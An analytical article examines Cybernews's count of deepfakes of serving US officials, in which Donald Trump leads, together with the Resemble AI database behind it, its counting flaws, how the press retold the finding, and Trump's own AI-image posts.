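# The Cybernews count of deepfakes of US officials, and why Donald Trump comes first

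## What Cybernews counted and what it found

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording in which someone has used AI to make a real person appear to do or say something they did not. Politicians are obvious subjects because recordings of their faces and voices are plentiful and most viewers recognise them. In April 2026 Cybernews, a Lithuanian website that covers computer security, published a count of deepfakes of senior US officials. It found 156 cases over about two years. Donald Trump accounted for 90 of them, Secretary of State Marco Rubio for 13 and Vice President JD Vance for 12.

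News coverage summarized this as a claim that Trump is the most deepfaked politician in the country. That could mean that more people make fakes of him than of anyone else, that criminals find his face the most useful, that fakes do him the most harm, or only that reporters write about fakes of him most often. His total also includes AI-made pictures of himself that he posts. Which of these meanings the 156 cases can support depends on what Cybernews counted as a case, whose cases it left out and where it got its data.

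The figures come from press accounts of the count rather than from Cybernews's own report. *The Digital Double*, from Tampa Free Press, has the most detail. *156 deepfakes of serving US officials recorded in two years*, from Compare the Cloud, adds the list of offices Cybernews covered. All the numbers that appear in both accounts match.

### Incidents, targets, victims and officials

Cybernews researchers searched a database compiled from public reports rather than collecting deepfakes themselves. The database belongs to Resemble AI, a company that sells tools to generate and detect synthetic media. Each entry, called an *incident*, may be a single picture that one account posted once or a campaign that posted hundreds of copies of the same fake.

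One incident can also cover several news stories. For 2025, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts, Resemble AI's researchers went through 3,253 stories and identified 1,567 incidents, or about two stories for each. The company advertises its *2025 Deepfake Threat Report* as "deduplicated", meaning that it counts several reports of the same fake as one entry. So Trump's 90 incidents don't correspond to 90 recordings or 90 articles, and the count doesn't measure how many people saw the fakes.

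Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database* tallies targets and victims separately. An incident's *target* is the person whose face or voice the fake imitates, and its *victim* is the person or group harmed. If a scammer clones Trump's voice for an advertisement and a pensioner loses her savings to it, Trump is the target and the pensioner is the victim.

Someone can rank high in a count of targets without being harmed or minding. Under the database's definition, Trump is the target even of an AI picture that his own account publishes. Readers who see in a news story that deepfakes "targeted" an official 90 times will probably imagine 90 attacks, but the definition also covers deepfakes that aren't attacks.

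A *serving official* is someone who held office when Cybernews made its count. The count covers the president, the vice president, Cabinet members, governors and members of Congress, and Cybernews put the number of these officials at 602. This equals the number of posts if the Cabinet means the heads of the 15 executive departments (the president and vice president + 15 department heads + 50 governors + 100 senators + 435 representatives).

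Many people whom a newspaper would call US officials are not in this group. The law firm Steptoe, in *AI tech evolution poses rising business and political risks*, describes a video from a Russian account in which a fake State Department official calls a Russian city a legitimate target for Ukrainian airstrikes. The secretary is the only State Department official among the 602, so the count excludes fakes of spokesmen and ambassadors, however harmful. It also excludes fakes of judges, generals, mayors and White House staff.

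### Who owns Cybernews

The publisher Mediatech launched Cybernews in 2019. In a job advertisement, *Artificial Intelligence Reporter (Cybernews)*, Mediatech calls the site "an independent media outlet" run by investigative journalists, researchers and security experts. Mediatech belongs to Tesonet, a Lithuanian technology group. In an interview with Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT, *Tesonet's head of investments sees the group's future in Lithuania*, Eglė Eidimtaitė listed Mediatech among Tesonet's own companies, alongside Nord Security, which makes NordVPN, and Surfshark, which also sells privacy and security subscriptions. Mediatech employs around 300 people, and Eidimtaitė called it the largest publisher in the Baltics.

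She also named its business model, affiliate marketing, in which a site links to products it recommends and earns a commission when a reader buys one. Cybernews' *Best password managers for 2026* is a typical case. It has a notice at the top that the site may earn commissions on what it recommends, and it ranks NordPass first, which is made by Cybernews' sister company Nord Security. *How we test password managers* says that the site discloses all affiliations upfront and follows strict testing protocols.

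Cybernews earns its money when readers arrive and click, so it benefits from any number that other sites will repeat, such as a ranking with Trump at the top. A reader who worries about fakes is also more likely to buy security software. These incentives give Cybernews no reason to put Rubio ahead of Vance, or to give Trump 90 incidents instead of 70. They probably affect which question a publisher chooses to ask, and how carefully it handles awkward categories, more than they affect the arithmetic.

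### The result

Of the 602 officials, 23 had at least one incident and the other 579 (96%) had none. Cybernews published the totals for the six officials with the most incidents, the number of officials with an incident, and the number of incidents involving Republicans (119). It also reported that one in five Cabinet members and 1.6% of the House had at least one incident. The shares in the table and the breakdowns after it are calculated from those figures.

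| Official | Office in April 2026 | Incidents | Share of 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | President | 90 | 57.7% |
| Marco Rubio | Secretary of state | 13 | 8.3% |
| JD Vance | Vice president | 12 | 7.7% |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Representative | 9 | 5.8% |
| Amy Klobuchar | Senator | 6 | 3.8% |
| Hakeem Jeffries | House minority leader | 5 | 3.2% |
| 17 others together | Various | 21 | 13.5% |

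The top three officials account for 115 incidents, or 73.7% of the total. Trump alone has 90, almost seven times as many as Rubio, and would fall behind him only if at least 78 of those were removed. Excluding the pictures Trump posts himself would leave him well ahead if they made up half of his total, but would put him behind Rubio if they made up nine tenths.

Below first place the order is much weaker. One more incident would put Vance level with Rubio, and one more would put Jeffries level with Klobuchar. Further down there is hardly any order, because the 17 officials outside the top six share only 21 incidents. Each has at least one, which leaves four more, so at least 13 of the 17 appear exactly once. Their rank and their presence on the list depend on whether one editor thought one fake was worth a story.

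The two published rates imply roughly how the 23 people divide by office. One in five of the 15 Cabinet members is three people, including Rubio. In the House, 1.6% of 435 members is seven people, including Ocasio-Cortez and Jeffries. Adding Trump and Vance makes 12. The remaining 11 must be among the 150 senators and governors, so about 7% of that group had an incident.

Tampa Free Press concludes from the low House figure that a politician who is not a household name is unlikely to be the subject of a deepfake. Compare the Cloud gives a similar explanation, that members of larger bodies have less public recognition and media visibility. Fame very likely matters, but the database depends on published reports, and a deepfake of an obscure representative is less likely to make the news. A fake of a first-term member that circulates in a few local Facebook groups may never reach a reporter.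 The 1.6% figure covers only reported fakes, so the actual rate could be a good deal higher.

#### Republicans and Democrats

Republicans account for 119 of the 156 incidents, or 76%. That leaves 37 for Democrats, a number that also fits the published statement that Democrats make up 56% of the cases once Trump is out. (There is no room for independents here, unless Cybernews grouped the ones who sit with the Democrats with that party.) The balance between the parties then swings as the best-known names come out of the count:

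| Incidents counted | Total | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 officials | 156 | 119 (76%) | 37 (24%) |
| Without Trump | 66 | 29 (44%) | 37 (56%) |
| Without Trump, Rubio and Vance | 41 | 4 (10%) | 37 (90%) |
| Without the top six | 21 | 4 (19%) | 17 (81%) |

Compare the Cloud writes that the Republican skew "partly" reflects Trump's share and that the distribution becomes more balanced without him. "Partly" is too weak, because the skew disappears when he is excluded. The resulting balance also depends on just two people, Rubio and Vance, who account for 25 of the remaining 29 Republican incidents.

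Although Republicans lead by number of incidents, most of the 23 officials are Democrats. The top three are Republicans, but only four incidents involve any other Republican, so the list includes at most seven Republicans and at least 16 Democrats. If Cybernews listed the whole Cabinet as Republican, two of those four incidents presumably involve the other Cabinet members on the list. In that case, all Republican senators, representatives and governors together account for at most two incidents.

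Three quarters of the incidents involve Republicans, but more than two thirds of the officials with an incident are Democrats. Neither figure is a good measure of which party's politicians attract more fakes. In April 2026 Republicans held the White House, and with it the most famous jobs in the count, while the best-known Democrats sat in Congress. Much of the apparent difference between the parties may come from the offices their politicians held.

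The party figures add up to 156 with no overlap, although a single fake can easily show two politicians. Cybernews may have counted such a fake once for each official, in which case 156 is the number of appearances and the number of separate incidents is somewhat smaller. Or it may have assigned each fake to one person, which would have required deciding who the main subject was. The published figures fit either method. The choice of method makes no practical difference to Trump's lead, but it could decide whether officials with one or two incidents are on the list.

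### The effect of counting only people now in office

The data begin on 11 March 2024 and run for about two years. Cybernews took the people in office in April 2026, at the end of that period, and looked back for fakes of them. This choice probably shaped the ranking more than any other Cybernews made.

In March 2024, Trump was a former president running for a new term. He did not take office until 20 January 2025, so for about ten of the roughly twenty-five months in the data, including the whole general election campaign, he was a private citizen and then president-elect. Fakes of him from that time count as deepfakes of a serving official because he later became one.

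The count includes fakes of Trump from the entire 2024 campaign but none of Joe Biden or Kamala Harris, the two Democrats who ran against him, because neither held office in April 2026. Biden was president for those same ten months, and Harris was vice president and, from the summer of 2024, the Democratic candidate for president. Even the fakes of them that Resemble AI recorded from their time in office are left out.

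If Harris had won in November 2024, the same search of the same database would have counted fakes of her from the campaign months instead of fakes of Trump, even though the fakes made before the election would be the same. This is a strange property for a measure of who is "most deepfaked", and it means the count can't show whether Trump attracted more fakes than Harris or Biden did in 2024.

In January 2024, a robocall imitating Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. It was one of the best-known deepfakes of an American president up to then, but it falls outside the count both because it came before the 11 March start date and because Biden has left office.

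Applying the current list of officials to past incidents also makes the figures for particular offices less clear. Rubio and Vance were both senators for the first ten months of the period. A 2024 incident involving Senator Rubio would now appear under the secretary of state and count toward the "one in five Cabinet members". The count leaves out Biden's Cabinet members and all incidents involving them. To measure how a particular job raises the risk of being imitated, researchers would need to sort the incidents by the office each person held on the day of the fake, and the published figures do not allow that.

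Cybernews's choice to leave out former officials makes sense for a reader such as a security officer in Washington who wants to know which current officials people already imitate. The list of 23 names is a reasonable starting point for that officer, though an official's absence from it may reflect thin press coverage.

### How the retellings changed the finding

Cybernews's count reached most readers through other sites, and the finding shifted on the way.

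Some of the changes are mistakes. Tampa Free Press calls Rubio a senator, more than a year after he left the Senate. It also dates a post on Trump's network Truth Social, which shows him with a "TRUMP 2028" sign, to November 2026, although the count came out in April 2026. If the month is right, the year must be 2024 or 2025, because the data covers no other Novembers. Neither mistake affects the totals.

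The technology site TechRadar made a more serious change. Moore's *New report claims Trump is the most-deepfaked US politicans* replaces the serving officials of the count with politicians in general, a group that, unlike serving officials, includes Biden and Harris. The headline also says that three figures "drive 74% of all threats", which presents the incidents as threats and the people shown in the fakes as their cause.

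Moore also attributes the concentration on a few names to scammers, who he says pick faces that will hook their victims. He writes that they have targeted Cabinet members, governors and members of Congress. Some fakes of politicians certainly are scams, but the published figures do not break down the fakes by who made them or why, so they cannot support an explanation of the whole pattern. Moore himself calls Trump's lead unsurprising because Trump is fond of posting mocked-up or deepfaked images of himself. Scammers' choice of faces does not explain those posts, which belong to the largest group in the data.

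SC Media's *Deepfake incidents targeting US officials rise*, a short item on a site for security professionals, still repeats the explanation about scammers, naming TechRadar as its source. By then the information had passed from news reports to Resemble AI's database, then to Cybernews's count, TechRadar and finally SC Media.

In TechRadar, Moore opens with the "growing use" of deepfakes of current officials and has a subheading that reads "Deepfake growth". SC Media went further, writing that the research indicates a "significant rise" in incidents over the past two years. Deepfakes of US officials may well have become more common, but the 156 in the headline is a single total for the whole period, which cannot show a rise. Showing one would take at least two figures, such as one for each year, from the same method and for the same group of people. Even then, turnover in office would complicate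 the comparison. Several of the people in the count became much more prominent in January 2025, and more fakes of them after that date could reflect their new jobs rather than any general growth.

Trump's 90 instances make up 58% of the 156 that involve serving officials. SC Media also writes that they make up 58% of "all recorded deepfakes", but Resemble AI's database held more than 2,000 incidents of every kind when Cybernews searched it, from fraud against companies to sexual images of private people. Trump's 90 are less than 4.5% of those.

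## The Resemble AI database behind the count

Resemble AI, whose database Cybernews searched, is based in Mountain View, California. It began in 2019 with voice cloning, which uses AI to produce new speech in a person's voice from recordings of them. It still builds speech generators, including a free one that has been downloaded more than five million times. Its detection software now covers fake audio, images and video.

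Resemble AI's incident figures are part of its marketing. The press release *Deepfakes Were an Enterprise Tech Problem; Now They Are Everyone's Problem* (2026) announced the company's totals for 2025 along with a browser extension, a bot that checks posts on X and three new features for corporate customers. Its *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025) ends with a page about the company's own detector and the "unprecedented demand" for it.

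The company also reports on ElevenLabs, a competitor that sells cloned voices, which it named in 89 cases in its *Q2 Deepfake Detection Report* (2025). The annual report also links audio fraud mainly to ElevenLabs, according to *Deepfake Threat Report*, a summary on the trade site Manufacturing.net. This may only reflect how many people use ElevenLabs.

Journalists supply the database's material, and some also use the company's products. Resemble AI gives newsrooms free use of its detector through its Press Access Tier. In January 2026, The New York Times ran a White House photo of an arrested activist through the detector and concluded that the White House had altered the photo.

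All this gives the company a reason to want a high total, and so to define incidents broadly. It has no obvious reason to favor one politician over another. But a broad definition adds more of whatever the press already covers, and the press covers Trump a great deal.

### How a fake becomes an entry

In April 2026 someone used Google's Gemini to make a video of Trump walking unsteadily out of what looks like Walter Reed, the military hospital near Washington. It spread on Facebook from 19 April, and the fact-checking site PolitiFact confirmed on 21 April that it was fake. Three days later Resemble AI's chief executive, Zohaib Ahmed (2026), described it in *The Deepfake Watchlist* as one of 90 Trump incidents in the company's database.

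The fact-check mattered because the database accepts only cases already reported publicly. Anyone can propose a case through an online form, but Resemble AI requires a link to a public article and asks people not to upload private media. The company also gathers cases from what it calls "global media coverage". It doesn't specify on its open web pages which outlets and languages it covers, or whether people or software do the searching. It emails its complete methodology to readers who request the annual report through a form.

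Resemble AI promises to check every submission before it appears but doesn't give the criteria it uses. It calls its incidents "verified", which could mean that staff tested the file with a detector or only that they trusted the outlet that called it fake.

The company then merges duplicates. This is clear enough when ten newspapers write about the same video, but the company's public pages give no rule for cases where a hundred accounts post slightly different versions of one fake Trump advertisement. Strict merging would count those posts as one incident, while looser merging could produce a dozen.

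Each entry has labels for the type of attack, medium, target, victim and severity. The public breakdowns have no category for who posted the fake, so readers can't use them to separate Trump's own posts from other people's fakes of him.

Ahmed gives the same totals as Cybernews but describes them as covering "US government officials" in general. He was probably repeating Cybernews's count, because Cybernews counted only current officials, and a new search that also included former ones, such as Joe Biden, would be very unlikely to produce the same total of 156.

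### What the database contains

In early December 2026 the database held 2,567 incidents, which the company had drawn from about 5,100 reports.

| Type of attack | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and reputation (including fake endorsements and defamation) | 807 | 31% |
| Political disinformation | 510 | 20% |
| Consumer fraud | 473 | 18% |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | 297 | 12% |
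| Child sexual abuse material | 256 | 10% |
| Corporate fraud | 215 | 8% |
| Other | 9 | under 1% |

Video makes up 39% of the entries, still images 35% and audio 19%. Resemble AI rates the impact of about two thirds of all incidents as low or minimal.

Public figures are the target in about 1,200 incidents, or 47%, but the victim in only 32%. In many of the remaining cases, someone presumably used a famous face to cheat or mislead other people. Resemble AI lists government targets separately from public figures. That category has only 146 entries, fewer than the 156 incidents Cybernews found for serving officials alone, so Cybernews must have looked beyond it, most likely by searching for names.

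According to Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026), 81% of the 1,567 incidents from 2025, or about 1,270, had coverage from only one outlet each, while 54 had five or more sources. If each source stands for one story, those 54 account for at least 1,000 of the year's 3,253 stories, so about 3% of the incidents received nearly a third of the coverage.

The company also gives the 2025 incidents a combined "reach" of 296.4 billion impressions. This measures the potential audience of the news coverage, so it doesn't show how many people saw a fake. Resemble AI describes the figure as 37 times the world's internet population, but it is roughly 37 times the world's total population.

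### Totals that don't agree

During 2025 Resemble AI published a report on each of the first three quarters. The first was by Magnus Solberg (2025), *Q1 2025 Deepfake Incident Report*. Its totals are hard to reconcile with the later ones:

| Period covered | Published | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | April 2025 | 163, elsewhere "over 170" |
| First quarter of 2025 | July 2025 | 345 |
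| Second quarter of 2025 | July 2025 | 487, elsewhere 226 "major" incidents |
| Third quarter of 2025 | October 2025 | 2,031 |
| All of 2025 | March 2026 | 1,567 unique, 3,253 reported |

The company's third-quarter figure of 2,031 incidents is 464 higher than its figure for the whole year. The most likely explanation is that it counted news stories in October and later merged those about the same incident, even though it called the 2,031 incidents "unique" at the time. The three latest quarterly figures add up to 2,863, which fits within the year's 3,253 reports.

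The third-quarter report contains two more signs of this. Its list of public figures has 24 incidents for the actor Will Smith, 15 for Barack Obama, 13 for Trump, 10 for Rubio and 6 for the basketball player LeBron James. These add up to 68, but the report's gender chart counts only 10 incidents with a male target. That chart covers about 130 cases, so the company may have sorted only a sample by gender, or counted merged cases in the chart and stories in the list. The report's timeline of major incidents also describes only one case involving Rubio, the fake messages that reached foreign ministers, which many outlets covered.

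One weakness of the explanation is that, if all the quarterly figures are counts of stories, only 390 remain for the last three months of 2025, about 80% fewer than in the previous quarter. A change in either how widely the company searched or what it counted could have caused that fall.

Rubio had 10 incidents in that single quarter and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had 7, while Cybernews gives them 13 and 9 for two years. If Cybernews had counted stories instead of incidents, one widely covered hoax could have put Rubio in second place. Cybernews probably searched the merged version, because Moore wrote in TechRadar that the database had over 2,000 cases when Cybernews used it, and unmerged stories from 2025 alone would have come to 3,253. Only a list of the 156 entries would show how well the merging worked for any one official.

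The early reports also contain clear mistakes. Solberg's timeline includes a flight attendant's discrimination suit against Delta Air Lines, but the description mentions no deepfake. An entry titled "Teacher Creates Student Deepfakes" instead describes a fake video of Trump, Vance and Volodymyr Zelensky fighting in the White House. The same text appears under its proper title a month earlier, so anyone searching that timeline for "Trump" would count the fight twice. The second-quarter report includes a fake of Trump and Elon Musk that played on screens at the housing department in February, which was in the first quarter. If errors like these remained in the database in 2026, they would tend to raise the totals of the people it mentions most.

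In the company's fraud figures for 2025, one category exceeds the total. The company reports $1.28 billion in documented losses from all deepfake fraud, but $1.34 billion from consumer fraud and another $74.9 million from corporate fraud. Overlap between the categories could make their sum exceed the total, but no single category can exceed it if both figures count the same losses. A late revision to the estimate for one $700 million consumer case could explain the gap. The error doesn't affect how often Trump appears, but it suggests that nobody compared the figures before publishing them.

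#### A database that keeps changing

The database has changed since the annual report. In early December 2026 it showed about 1,600 incidents for the previous 365 days, 57% more than in the 365 days before that, so the earlier period, which ended in early December 2025, had about 1,000. That period shares eleven months with calendar year 2025, for which the company had reported 1,567 incidents. The rest of December 2025 can't account for the difference, because the monthly chart's scale stops at 330. Since March, Resemble AI may have merged more duplicates, removed weak entries or changed the dates of some. Any of these would be reasonable maintenance, but someone who repeated Cybernews's search today might not find 90 incidents for Trump.

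Late additions have the opposite effect and can make recent totals too low. The live page showed one incident for the last 30 days and none for the last seven, after 16 to 39 in every week from August to early November. The company probably adds cases in batches, or its collection system had broken down, since people did not stop making deepfakes in November. Delays are common in this kind of work. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database, a separate public catalogue, added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, including one from 2020. Cybernews may have missed some fakes from the last weeks of its period for the same reason, although Ahmed included the Walter Reed video within days.

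The database probably has few fakes from the 2024 campaign. If it had only slightly more than 2,000 cases in April 2026, and 1,567 of them came from 2025, fewer than 500 remain for most of 2024 and the first months of 2026. At the recent pace of about 130 a month, January through March 2026 would account for nearly 400 of those. Most of Trump's 90 incidents therefore probably date from his presidency. In that case, leaving out Biden and Kamala Harris removed fewer incidents than the dates suggest. The count would also cover little of the election year, when interest in political deepfakes was high.

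### How press coverage can create a ranking

A press-based count includes a fake only if a news outlet or similar public source has reported it, which can distort a ranking. Suppose that people make 100 deepfakes of a famous senator and 100 of a little-known representative, and that reporters cover nine of the senator's and one of the representative's. The database then has nine entries for the senator and one for the representative. A reader would conclude that deepfake makers target the senator nine times as often, although they target both equally.

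If people made 300 fakes of the representative instead, the database would have about three entries, and the senator would still be far ahead. With 100 fakes, the representative might not appear, like the 96% of officials for whom Cybernews found nothing. If each fake has an independent 1% chance of coverage, the chance that reporters miss all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Merging duplicates doesn't remove the bias toward widely covered fakes. Suppose the people who compile a database come across one news story in five. They have a 20% chance of finding a fake that one outlet covered, but an 89% chance of finding at least one story about a fake that ten outlets covered. Merging reduces each fake they find to a single entry, but the widely covered fake is still much more likely to be in the database.

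If there were as many fakes of Rubio as of Trump, Trump's lead over Rubio in the count would mean that reporters were about seven times as likely to cover a fake of Trump. Press attention alone probably doesn't explain so large a difference between a president and his secretary of state, but it could easily explain a gap between Trump and an ordinary member of the House.

The bias could also lower Trump's count in some cases. Fakes of him are so common that a new one may go unreported, while the first fake of a governor may well make the local paper. Measuring the effect would require a sample of fakes collected directly from social media, whether or not anyone had written about them.

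### Two databases with published rules

Other researchers had already tried to define what to count. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images*, a map of deepfakes in elections worldwide, begins on 1 September 2023, shortly before fake recordings of a party leader spread ahead of Slovakia's parliamentary election. It covers AI-made images, audio and video that involve a politician's likeness, come from a candidate or party, or relate directly to an election.

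A case qualifies if it drew international media coverage or a fact-check. If only a small or local outlet reported it, the staff look for a second source, such as another outlet, an academic study or an expert's analysis. Fakes that tell the same story and appear at about the same time count as one entry. The staff note when the use of AI is disputed and delete an entry if the recording proves authentic.

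These rules would probably shrink Resemble AI's list. Four in five of its 2025 incidents are each sourced to a single outlet, and those from small local outlets would need a second source. Under the rule on campaigns, the hundred slightly different advertisements would count once if they told the same story in the same weeks.

Walker, Schiff and Schiff built the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database at Purdue University and introduced it in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024). They began collecting cases in June 2023 and included some from as far back as 2017, mainly from the United States. Their definition covers deepfakes that feature or comment on prominent political figures or important political issues and events, so a deepfake of an explosion can qualify even if no politician appears in it. They also include "cheapfakes", which people make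 with simpler editing tools.

They started from news reports about well-known fakes and followed the links to other articles and social media posts, a method called snowball sampling. In the first phase they left out audio-only recordings, partly to keep the work manageable and partly because people tend to believe what they see. They also excluded highly inflammatory sexual or violent material. A ranking from their database would therefore miss cloned-voice phone calls and many of the sexual fakes of politicians.

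Both projects still depend heavily on the press, so both favor famous people. The German Marshall Fund acknowledges that it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to cover every deepfake online, and Walker and her colleagues looked for cases that had gained public attention. The counts are incomplete, but an outsider can use the projects' written rules to work out which kinds of fakes are missing. The Social Media Lab's *DeepfakesTracker.org Launches to Combat Deepfake Disinformation* (2024) describes a different approach, in which a Canadian university's tracker lists deepfakes that fact-checkers have examined.

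The Purdue database also records much more detail about each case. Walker and colleagues list separately who made the fake, who shared it and whom it shows. They also note whether the person sharing it presented it as real, and what the purpose seems to have been, from political interference to satire or entertainment. They admit that judging purpose is partly subjective. Identifying the account that shared a picture is usually much easier, and with that information a researcher could divide Trump's total into fakes he shared himself and fakes shared by others.

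## AI images of Trump posted by Trump's own accounts

Some of Trump's 90 incidents began on his own account. A *self-posted AI image* is an AI-made picture or video of a person, posted from that person's own account. Trump posts his on Truth Social, and the White House often posts similar ones on X. It is debatable whether a count of deepfakes should include these posts, and how much they explain why Trump ranks first.

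### The pope, the medbed and the fighter jet

On 2 May 2025, less than two weeks after Pope Francis died, Trump's account posted a picture of Trump in papal robes and headdress. The White House's X account posted it too. 404 Media's *The AI Slop Presidency* counted it among at least seven AI-made or AI-altered items that the administration posted that weekend. Trump said he had nothing to do with the picture and that somebody else had made it "in fun". Asked about Catholics who took offense, he replied, "They can't take a joke?" Hardly anyone could have mistaken the picture for a real event, since the papacy was vacant and Trump was plainly not a candidate.

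The "medbed" video was easier to believe. A medbed is an imaginary bed that cures every disease, and some conspiracy theorists think that the authorities are hiding it. On the last weekend of September 2025, Trump's account posted a fake Fox News segment in which he and his daughter-in-law Lara Trump promoted the beds. Presidents do announce health programs on television, so to recognize the fake, viewers had to know that medbeds don't exist or notice flaws in the video. Trump may not have known that it was fake, according to The New York Times' *How Trump Is Using Fake Imagery* (2025), which does not identify the video's maker. The post soon disappeared, and the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that Trump had seen the video, posted it and taken it down, and that "he has the right to do that".

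On 18 October 2025, as millions of people joined "No Kings" protests against him, Trump's account posted a video in which he wears a crown, flies a fighter jet labeled "King Trump" and drops what looks like excrement on protesters. The New York Times does not name this video's maker either. Viewers were unlikely to think the flight was real. The best-known defense came from Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, who said the president was "using satire to make a point", according to TIME. The day before the video appeared, the White House had told The New York Times that no leader had used social media more creatively than Trump.

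"Posted by Trump" means only that his account posted something. Leavitt said he often does the posting himself, but his executive assistant, Natalie Harp, also brings him printed drafts, some adapted from other people's posts. About two thirds of the AI items in NBC News' *On Truth Social, Trump has embraced AI media to attack foes* were direct posts from his account and the rest were reposts, although many of the direct posts had probably appeared elsewhere first. A group of supporters called the Dilley 3000 Meme Team made a video of his budget director as the Grim Reaper, and a picture of Trump with a Nobel Peace Prize came from the X account of Israel's prime minister.

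### How many there are

News organizations have counted these posts over different periods and with different rules. *The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025), a PolitiFact analysis, found 36 Truth Social posts that used AI between Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and late October. Of these, 21 promoted or glorified Trump and his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three supported his position on an issue. One of those three showed the Statue of Liberty wearing a sign that read "gift from a foreign nation", in reply to criticism of the jet Trump had accepted from Qatar. The White House's X account had made at least 14 more AI posts.

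The New York Times found at least 62 posts with AI imagery since late 2022. Its reporters used detection software and examined the posts themselves. They excluded anything they could not clearly identify as AI, as well as real videos altered mainly with an AI filter. At least 21 posts were fantasies about Trump himself, 19 supported his 2024 campaign, 14 attacked opponents and seven promoted his policies. The campaign posts all predate the period PolitiFact covered. Excluding them leaves 43, fairly close to PolitiFact's 36.

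The pace changed in 2026. The Financial Times checked more than 2,700 posts from the first months of the year and found at least 75 with AI-made images, according to its analysis, republished by The Irish Times (2026). Its conservative method probably missed some. Of the 75, ten were posted from January through March, eight in April, and 57 in the first three weeks of May.

Trump then posted more AI images in a day than PolitiFact had found in nine months. On 26 July his account posted over 40, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026). Many were about the war with Iran. Cove's *Donald Trump floods Truth Social with AI images targeting Iran* describes three versions of one scene, in which Trump stands on a captured oil tanker alone, then with American soldiers, then with men leaping into the sea. A database could reasonably count these as three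 fakes or as one.

Trump's accounts made more than 1,000 posts of all kinds in August and another 37 on 6 September, according to Forster (2026) in *Trump, 80, Slips Into AI Fantasy in 37-Post Spree*. Not all of the 37 used AI, but Gizmodo's *Trump’s Ten-Hour AI Social Media Bender Sparks Fresh Fears of Cognitive Decline* reports dozens of AI images that day. Headlines about "sprees" often don't separate AI posts from the rest. During a spree on 9 May, nine of 16 posts had AI imagery, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 79, Unloads Avalanche of AI Slop in Truth Social Spiral* (2026).

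In October, Trump's account posted a picture of a White House column before and after restoration. Google's detection tool labeled the picture as made or edited with OpenAI's software, according to gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026). Reddit users had noticed that the number of steps beside the column differed between the before and after views.

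The New York Times counted 62 AI posts or images and the Financial Times counted 75. Adding those from the sprees of 26 July and 6 September gives about 200 since late 2022. The true number is higher, because these counts leave out the last weeks of 2025 and most of the summer of 2026. More than half of the 200 came after Cybernews published its count in April 2026, so they cannot be among the 90 it counted for Trump.

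### Whether a self-posted image is a deepfake

A deepfake, as defined at the start, has to show a real person. Many of Trump's AI posts don't, including the restored column, and others show somebody else. In September 2026 his account posted a picture of the actor Robert De Niro, one of his harshest critics, in a "Trump Is My President" shirt. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Robert De Niro With 'Trump Is My President' Shirt* (2026) identified the picture as AI-made. Its target is De Niro, even though Trump posted it. So not all 200 posts are deepfakes of Trump, though he appears in them more often than any other character. NBC News found posts showing him as a pole vaulter, a train conductor and a member of the rock band Journey.

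Realism is harder to judge because a picture can look like a photograph and still show something that nobody believes, as the pope picture and the jet video do. A cartoon of Trump firing the chairman of the Federal Reserve doesn't look like a photograph. A strict reading of "appears to do or say something" would exclude the cartoon, and perhaps the jet video, but keep the medbed video. Databases are rarely that strict, partly because viewers disagree about what is obviously fake. When Trump's account posted a fake arrest of Barack Obama in July 2025, one Truth Social user asked, "Is this real footage of Obama being arrested????"

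Trump may not have consented to everything his account publishes. He denied any part in the pope picture, and staff may post some of the others. At most, his consent covers his own face, not Obama's, De Niro's or the protesters'. Nor can anyone tell from a picture alone whether its subject agreed to it. In September 2026 an X user claimed that Trump had posted a picture of himself in a uniform covered in medals, but Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Post Photo Of Himself In Military Uniform* (2026) found no such post on his account. Lead Stories (2026) confirmed that he had posted a similar picture a month earlier, showing him in uniform between the generals George Patton and Douglas MacArthur. A researcher sorting fakes of Trump by who posted them would have to check each one in this way.

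The remaining test, intent to deceive, would exclude the most. Joshua Tucker, who studies social media and politics at New York University, told AFP that he saw Trump's posts more as "campaigning through trolling", in The Standard's version of the story. The jet video is not a deepfake by this test. The medbed video may not be one either if Trump believed it, though whoever made it very likely meant to fool people. Anyone compiling a database by this test would have to guess the motives of creators who are often anonymous.

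Under the usual definition, an AI image can be a deepfake even if the person shown didn't object and nobody was fooled, so Resemble AI and Cybernews were entitled to include Trump's posts.

### The photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

In January 2026, federal agents in Minnesota arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest. The White House's X account then posted a version altered to show Levy Armstrong crying (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*). This was the photograph The New York Times checked with Resemble AI's detector.

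The picture meets every test that the pope portrait fails. It looked like an ordinary news photograph of a real event, so viewers had no reason to suspect it. Levy Armstrong was both its target and its victim: she did not agree to it, and it made her look broken by her arrest. People could easily expose the alteration because Noem had already published the original, but most subjects of a fake can't count on that.

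The false picture of Levy Armstrong that the White House published is also missing from the 156 incidents, because the count is limited to serving officials and she is a private citizen. The count can still include a picture of Trump as pope, which did him no obvious harm.

### Jokes, satire and the critics' reply

When asked about the Levy Armstrong picture, White House communications official Kaelan Dorr wrote that the "memes will continue". The administration had defended its cartoons the same way in July 2025, when the White House posted that nothing in the Constitution says "we can't post banger memes". The argument is that these posts are jokes, that their audience understands them and that critics lack a sense of humor.

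This is a good argument about many of the posts. Rodriguez-Feo Vileira (2025), in the Associated Press article *Trump's team keeps posting AI portraits of him*, calls the portraits "self-evident in their fictitiousness" and compares them with older political imagery, such as the log cabins that helped William Henry Harrison win the presidency in 1840. Cartoonists have also long drawn politicians doing things they never did.

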